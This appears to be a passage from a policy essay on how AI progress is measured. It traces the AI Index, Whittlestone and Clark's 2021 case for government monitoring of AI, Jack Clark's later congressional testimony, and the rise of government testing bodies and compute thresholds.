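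The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) kept the charts of ImageNet accuracy, training time and training cost, and added a feature on harder tests than ImageNet. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2022) used MLPerf to give the training times of the top systems on a range of tasks, so the measure depended less on one ageing dataset. Even with these changes, the index still needed new tests. In 2026 Stanford HAI reported that AI's capabilities were still improving while the frameworks for evaluating and governing it were falling behind.

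Tests of AI-generated images can become less useful as the images improve, even when people are the judges. In 2019 the AI Index scored image generators with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses a neural network to compare the features of generated images with those of real ones. A lower score usually means more realistic images. The staff used it partly because they lacked large studies of human opinion, and they noted that beyond a certain level of realism, quality becomes subjective. The 2021 edition compared these scores with real life.

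By December 2026, studies had tested how well people could identify AI-generated images. According to Epoch AI, American adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, and guessing would give 50%. Asking people to spot the fake can therefore no longer show much difference between leading image generators.

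## Clark's case for measurement by governments

By January 2020 Clark was asking for better official data on AI. He told Maguire that technological change had usually led to "revolution, war, or economic collapse", and that AI's effect on the workforce could be extremely messy. He also had "an almost naive belief" that policymakers would deal with the disruption better if they had better data. He said "we're kind of blind" on employment. To measure it better, a country would need decent censuses of individual industries, which a national statistics office can run, unlike a university project with a small staff.

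AI's effect on employment was still unclear in October 2026, when Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote that it was "still too early to predict the toll on employment" and that AI had had no apparent impact on the job market so far. In the same article, *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026), she cited IMF research from Asia and the Pacific in which employers' demand had fallen by about 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI. The AI Index had reported that spring that employment of young American software developers was falling. These findings are compatible, because losses in a few occupations can disappear in national totals, but they leave finance ministers unsure how large the problem is. IMF staff had called in April for better tracking of AI adoption and its effects on workers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges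 Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026).

### Six problems from the 2019 workshop

The AI Index had already asked outside experts what made AI so hard to measure. Its workshop at Stanford on 30 October 2019 included over 40 talks. In *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), the project's manager and two members of its committee reduced the discussions to six problems:

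1. What counts as AI?
2. What counts as progress, beyond a higher score on a public dataset?
3. How can researchers improve bibliometric data and use it to trace AI's effects?
4. How does AI affect the economy, especially jobs?
5. How does it affect society, including human rights and sustainable development?
6. How can anyone measure the risks of systems already in use?

The first problem affects most of the others. Susan Woodward of Sandhill Econometrics asked whether an "AI company" was one that made AI tools, one that used them, or both. Any total for AI jobs or AI investment depends on the answer.

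The economist Susan Athey described a difficulty that applies to policy of any kind. Researchers who want to know whether a school programme raises earnings can't wait ten years, so they need a short-term measure that predicts the long-term result. If they choose badly, people may improve the measure while making the result worse. Mohsen Bayati gave the medical example of data-analysis methods, many of which had done well in publications but were little used in healthcare, partly because a good score didn't mean that a method would work under real-world constraints.

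### The 2021 proposal

Clark set out the case for measurement by governments in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021). His co-author, Jess Whittlestone, worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their argument has three steps.

Clark and his co-author began by claiming that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI. Facial recognition, video recommendation systems and tools for faking videos had all spread before officials were ready for the consequences. Governments mostly learned about AI by calling experts together when a question came up, which was too slow. They used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had nothing comparable for AI.

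Clark's second point was that much of the necessary data already existed. Researchers published most of their papers openly and reported their results on shared benchmarks. The technologies causing trouble in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade, so governments could have followed them long before they reached the public. Some future progress also looked predictable, because researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance.

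Whittlestone and Clark concluded that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI. The first two steps of their argument don't establish this alone, since a government could pay a university or a consultancy for the information. They gave three further reasons for doing the work in-house. It would fit policymakers' needs more closely, train public servants to understand the technology, and make governments less dependent on others. Outside researchers could still do some of the work, as long as governments set the objectives and kept the core datasets and tools.

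They also thought existing indexes were limited, because the organisations running them tended to lack a government's access to national data and some might not last. They included the AI Index, which Clark was then helping to lead, among the examples in their notes.

#### Measurement and monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something. Monitoring means measuring over time so that changes become visible.

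Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, evaluated more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. The two wanted governments to repeat such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their systems and earlier results may no longer hold.

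They proposed tracking three main things:

- **Deployed systems**, for bias, reliability in unfamiliar conditions and possible misuse.
- **Research progress**, through papers, benchmarks and open-source code.
- **The inputs to AI**, meaning who has the talent, the data and the computing power.

Some of the most useful information would come from comparing measures. If many researchers were publishing on a subject but benchmark scores were barely improving, the field might need targeted help. Extra funding might have a large effect in a field where scores were rising quickly despite few papers. A government could also compare an image classifier's score on ImageNet with its score on deliberately difficult versions of it. If only the first score rose, classifiers would be getting better at the standard test without becoming more reliable.

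Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government could easily set up a measurement office that had no connection to actual decisions. They therefore recommended starting with small projects, each tied to a policy need. These are six of the eight they suggested:

| Policy question | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| Whom do AI datasets leave out? | Review existing datasets and fund new ones to fill the gaps |
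| How competitive is the country in AI? | Analyse research papers and technical results |
| How quickly are capabilities such as industrial robotics improving? | Hold competitions |
| How might AI change people's jobs? | Track the use of AI for particular economic tasks |
| What harm are AI systems doing? | Record cases nationally |
| Which companies or institutions might need regulating? | Track their shares of talent, data and computing power |

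The proposal required little of companies because governments would test commercially available products with no more access than an ordinary customer. Whittlestone and Clark rejected giving governments privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. They allowed one partial exception for national security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats.

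#### Three predictions

If governments didn't act, Whittlestone and Clark expected some version of the following:

1. Companies would take advantage of the lack of measurement to release AI that harmed other people, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
2. Companies would know more and more that governments didn't. New products would catch policymakers by surprise, and they would pass hurried and badly informed laws.
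3. Someone else would fill the gap, most likely organisations with private funding, whose measurements would serve narrow commercial interests instead of the public's.

### What Clark asked for afterwards

Clark took the proposal to the US Senate in September 2022. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2022), which he signed as a co-founder of Anthropic and co-chair of the AI Index, he asked for more investment in "measurement and monitoring" of AI at home and abroad. He argued that the United States needed to know whether it was ahead or behind, and used AI Index figures to show that the answer varied by measure. China produced over 60% more AI publications than the United States in 2021, but American conference papers received the largest share of citations.

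Clark wanted NIST to find out where better tests were most needed and then create them. Wide testing matters because developers don't always know what they have built. After OpenAI released GPT-3, for example, outside users discovered that it could do some basic programming. Clark also had a practical interest in the request, telling the senators that Anthropic tried to use every outside test it could find and couldn't get enough.

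His chapter *Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark, 2023) began with the sentence "Good governance depends on good information."

In February 2024 Clark argued that measurement also required public computing power. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2024), he told a House committee that developing a large AI system had cost $10,000 to $100,000 before 2020, which a university could afford, but that training a leading system cost $50 million to $100 million by 2022 and 2023. Anthropic gave some outside researchers free or subsidised access to its models, but Clark said this was no substitute for public facilities. Providing access took money and staff time, and Anthropic had no good way to judge which research deserved it. He supported a National AI Research Resource, a shared computing facility for academics, partly because it could become a "legitimate third-party" for assessing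 the safety of AI systems.

Clark also worked on measuring computing power internationally, as one of three co-chairs of an OECD expert group on the subject. The other two were an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a British civil servant. In 2023 the OECD published *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, which found that no country had sufficient data on its own AI computing capacity. The OECD's staff wrote it in consultation with the group, so the text isn't Clark's own. The OECD later worked with researchers from Oxford University Innovation on a method for estimating where in the world public cloud computing for AI is available. This is close to what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, since an intergovernmental body identified a gap in the data and then brought in outside experts to help fill it.

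By June 2025 Clark was emphasizing national security more. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he asked Congress to invest in testing at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The 2021 proposal had relied heavily on public benchmarks, but he now wanted the government to design its own tests and keep them private so that developers couldn't game them.

Clark returned to the general argument in *Import AI 446* (Clark, 2026). He wrote that measurement makes a property of an AI system visible to more people, who can then work out how to "wire that measurement into governance".

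### What governments have built since

Governments have adopted parts of the proposal. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and work that began at NIST the same year led to CAISI. Both employ technical staff to test AI models, which gives their governments some of the in-house expertise that Whittlestone and Clark wanted.

These bodies go further than the 2021 paper in one respect. Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement with NIST in August 2024, and Clark testified that the agency had tested models before the company released them, which an ordinary customer can't do. But Clark also stressed that Anthropic kept "full autonomy" over whether and when to release a model, so NIST could only inform the decision.

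The results can also be hard for the public to see. A writer who helped start NIST's AI safety work argued in Tech Policy Press that CAISI should publish some evaluations of leading models alongside its classified ones. The writer also compared current practice to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when it is too late to learn which step went wrong.

Laws now use some of the same measures. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Whittlestone and Clark had suggested watching for large uses of computing power as an early warning, and this threshold makes that idea a legal test. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious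 safety incidents.

Such a threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 10^24 in two years. At the fastest, it would need about 3 × 10^21, far below the threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable by running it for longer on each problem, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't measure.

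Ranking products has a different weakness. Whittlestone and Clark hoped governments would publish lists of the fairest AI systems, so that companies would compete for the top spot. Gasser and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI's Measurement Trap* that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers learn what evaluators look for, and their models get better at the test without necessarily becoming safer or more useful. Clark's request for non-public tests partly answers this objection, but buyers can't use a ranking they aren't allowed to see.

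Whittlestone and Clark assumed in 2021 that governments could learn a great deal from published research and products on sale. The biggest change since then is that less information is available. Companies now disclose less about their leading models, as the 2026 AI Index reported. By late 2026 the leading laboratories also had stronger models that they hadn't released, which a government with only a customer's access can't test. Pre-release testing helps when a company intends to sell a model, but may miss one that it keeps for its own use. The proposal's main limitation now is that it asks little of companies, although this made it easy for them to accept.

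Anthropic went much further in June 2026, when it proposed that Congress require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and give the government authority to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal one. These are company positions, but they fit what Clark told an IMF panel that October. He said that the toys he bought for his children were more heavily regulated than the AI he worked on, and that "it cannot only be companies making these decisions", according to *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

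#### How the predictions fared

Whittlestone and Clark's three predictions are hard to score because they were about what would happen if governments did nothing. Governments have since acted, mostly after 2022, but less than the paper recommended.

The first prediction is too broad to test well. Reports of harm from AI have increased, but some of that harm would probably have happened even with good measurement.

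The second was half right. The gap between what companies and governments know has widened in at least one important way, since companies have models outsiders can't examine. But lawmaking in Washington has been slow rather than hurried. Anthropic's Dario Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could be transformed in the several years Congress might take to act. He also thought better information wouldn't be enough. Anthropic and others had pressed for transparency laws and data on AI's labour effects because little else seemed politically possible.

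The third prediction, about private measurement, applies to Clark's own work.

### Company money and Clark's employers

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026 with Clark in charge, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The institute brought together three research teams, which test the limits of AI systems, study how people use them and track their economic effects. Anthropic says the institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and promises to report on it candidly.

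That access is valuable, and neither the AI Index nor most governments have it, but it also makes the results hard to check. In 2021 Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and hold the core data, whereas at the institute a company does both. This matches the first half of the prediction, that private money would fill the gap. Whether the institute's measurements serve narrow commercial interests will depend on what it publishes, particularly when the findings are bad for Anthropic.

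Clark testified to Congress in 2025 that Anthropic had tested two versions of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found both about six months behind the best American models on some security-related tests. Some public tests had suggested a smaller gap. Anthropic was therefore assessing a competitor with tests that members of Congress couldn't easily repeat, and Clark used the same testimony to ask for tighter controls on chip exports to China. To his credit, he also reported that R1 had beaten Anthropic's latest models on the hardest questions in one evaluation about biological weapons. He concluded that the government should have its own tests.

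The AI Index raises a milder version of the same problem. It took company money from the start, and by 2020 its sponsors were McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, Genpact, AI21 Labs and PwC, according to Mishra and colleagues. At least three of the six had close ties to the steering committee. Clark worked for OpenAI, James Manyika worked for McKinsey, and Yoav Shoham had co-founded AI21 Labs. After Clark moved to Anthropic, the Index he helped run tracked his employer and its competitors.

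Any one company had limited influence because academics outnumbered company employees on the committee, most of the data came from outside organisations, and the staff published it for anyone to check. The project called itself independent, and its 2021 mission statement, reproduced on the OECD's page about Clark, promised "unbiased, rigorously vetted" data. The open data is better evidence than these statements of aims, because outsiders can use it to find mistakes.

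Open data lets readers check a published chart, but they still can't easily tell which other charts the committee considered or why it chose this one. One example is the 3.4-month doubling time for training compute, which later studies didn't bear out. The figure came from OpenAI, a sponsor, and Clark had helped with the research behind it. Nothing about the episode suggests a commercial motive, and a committee without ties to OpenAI might have published the figure too.

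Clark has acknowledged his mixed position. He told Axios (January 2024) that Anthropic wanted to be "quite honest brokers" of information for lawmakers. In his introduction to the text of his October 2026 IMF lecture, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he described himself as a narrator of what was happening in AI, one of the people making it happen, and a translator between communities. He wrote that he was trying to be truthful and to be clear about his "own culpability".
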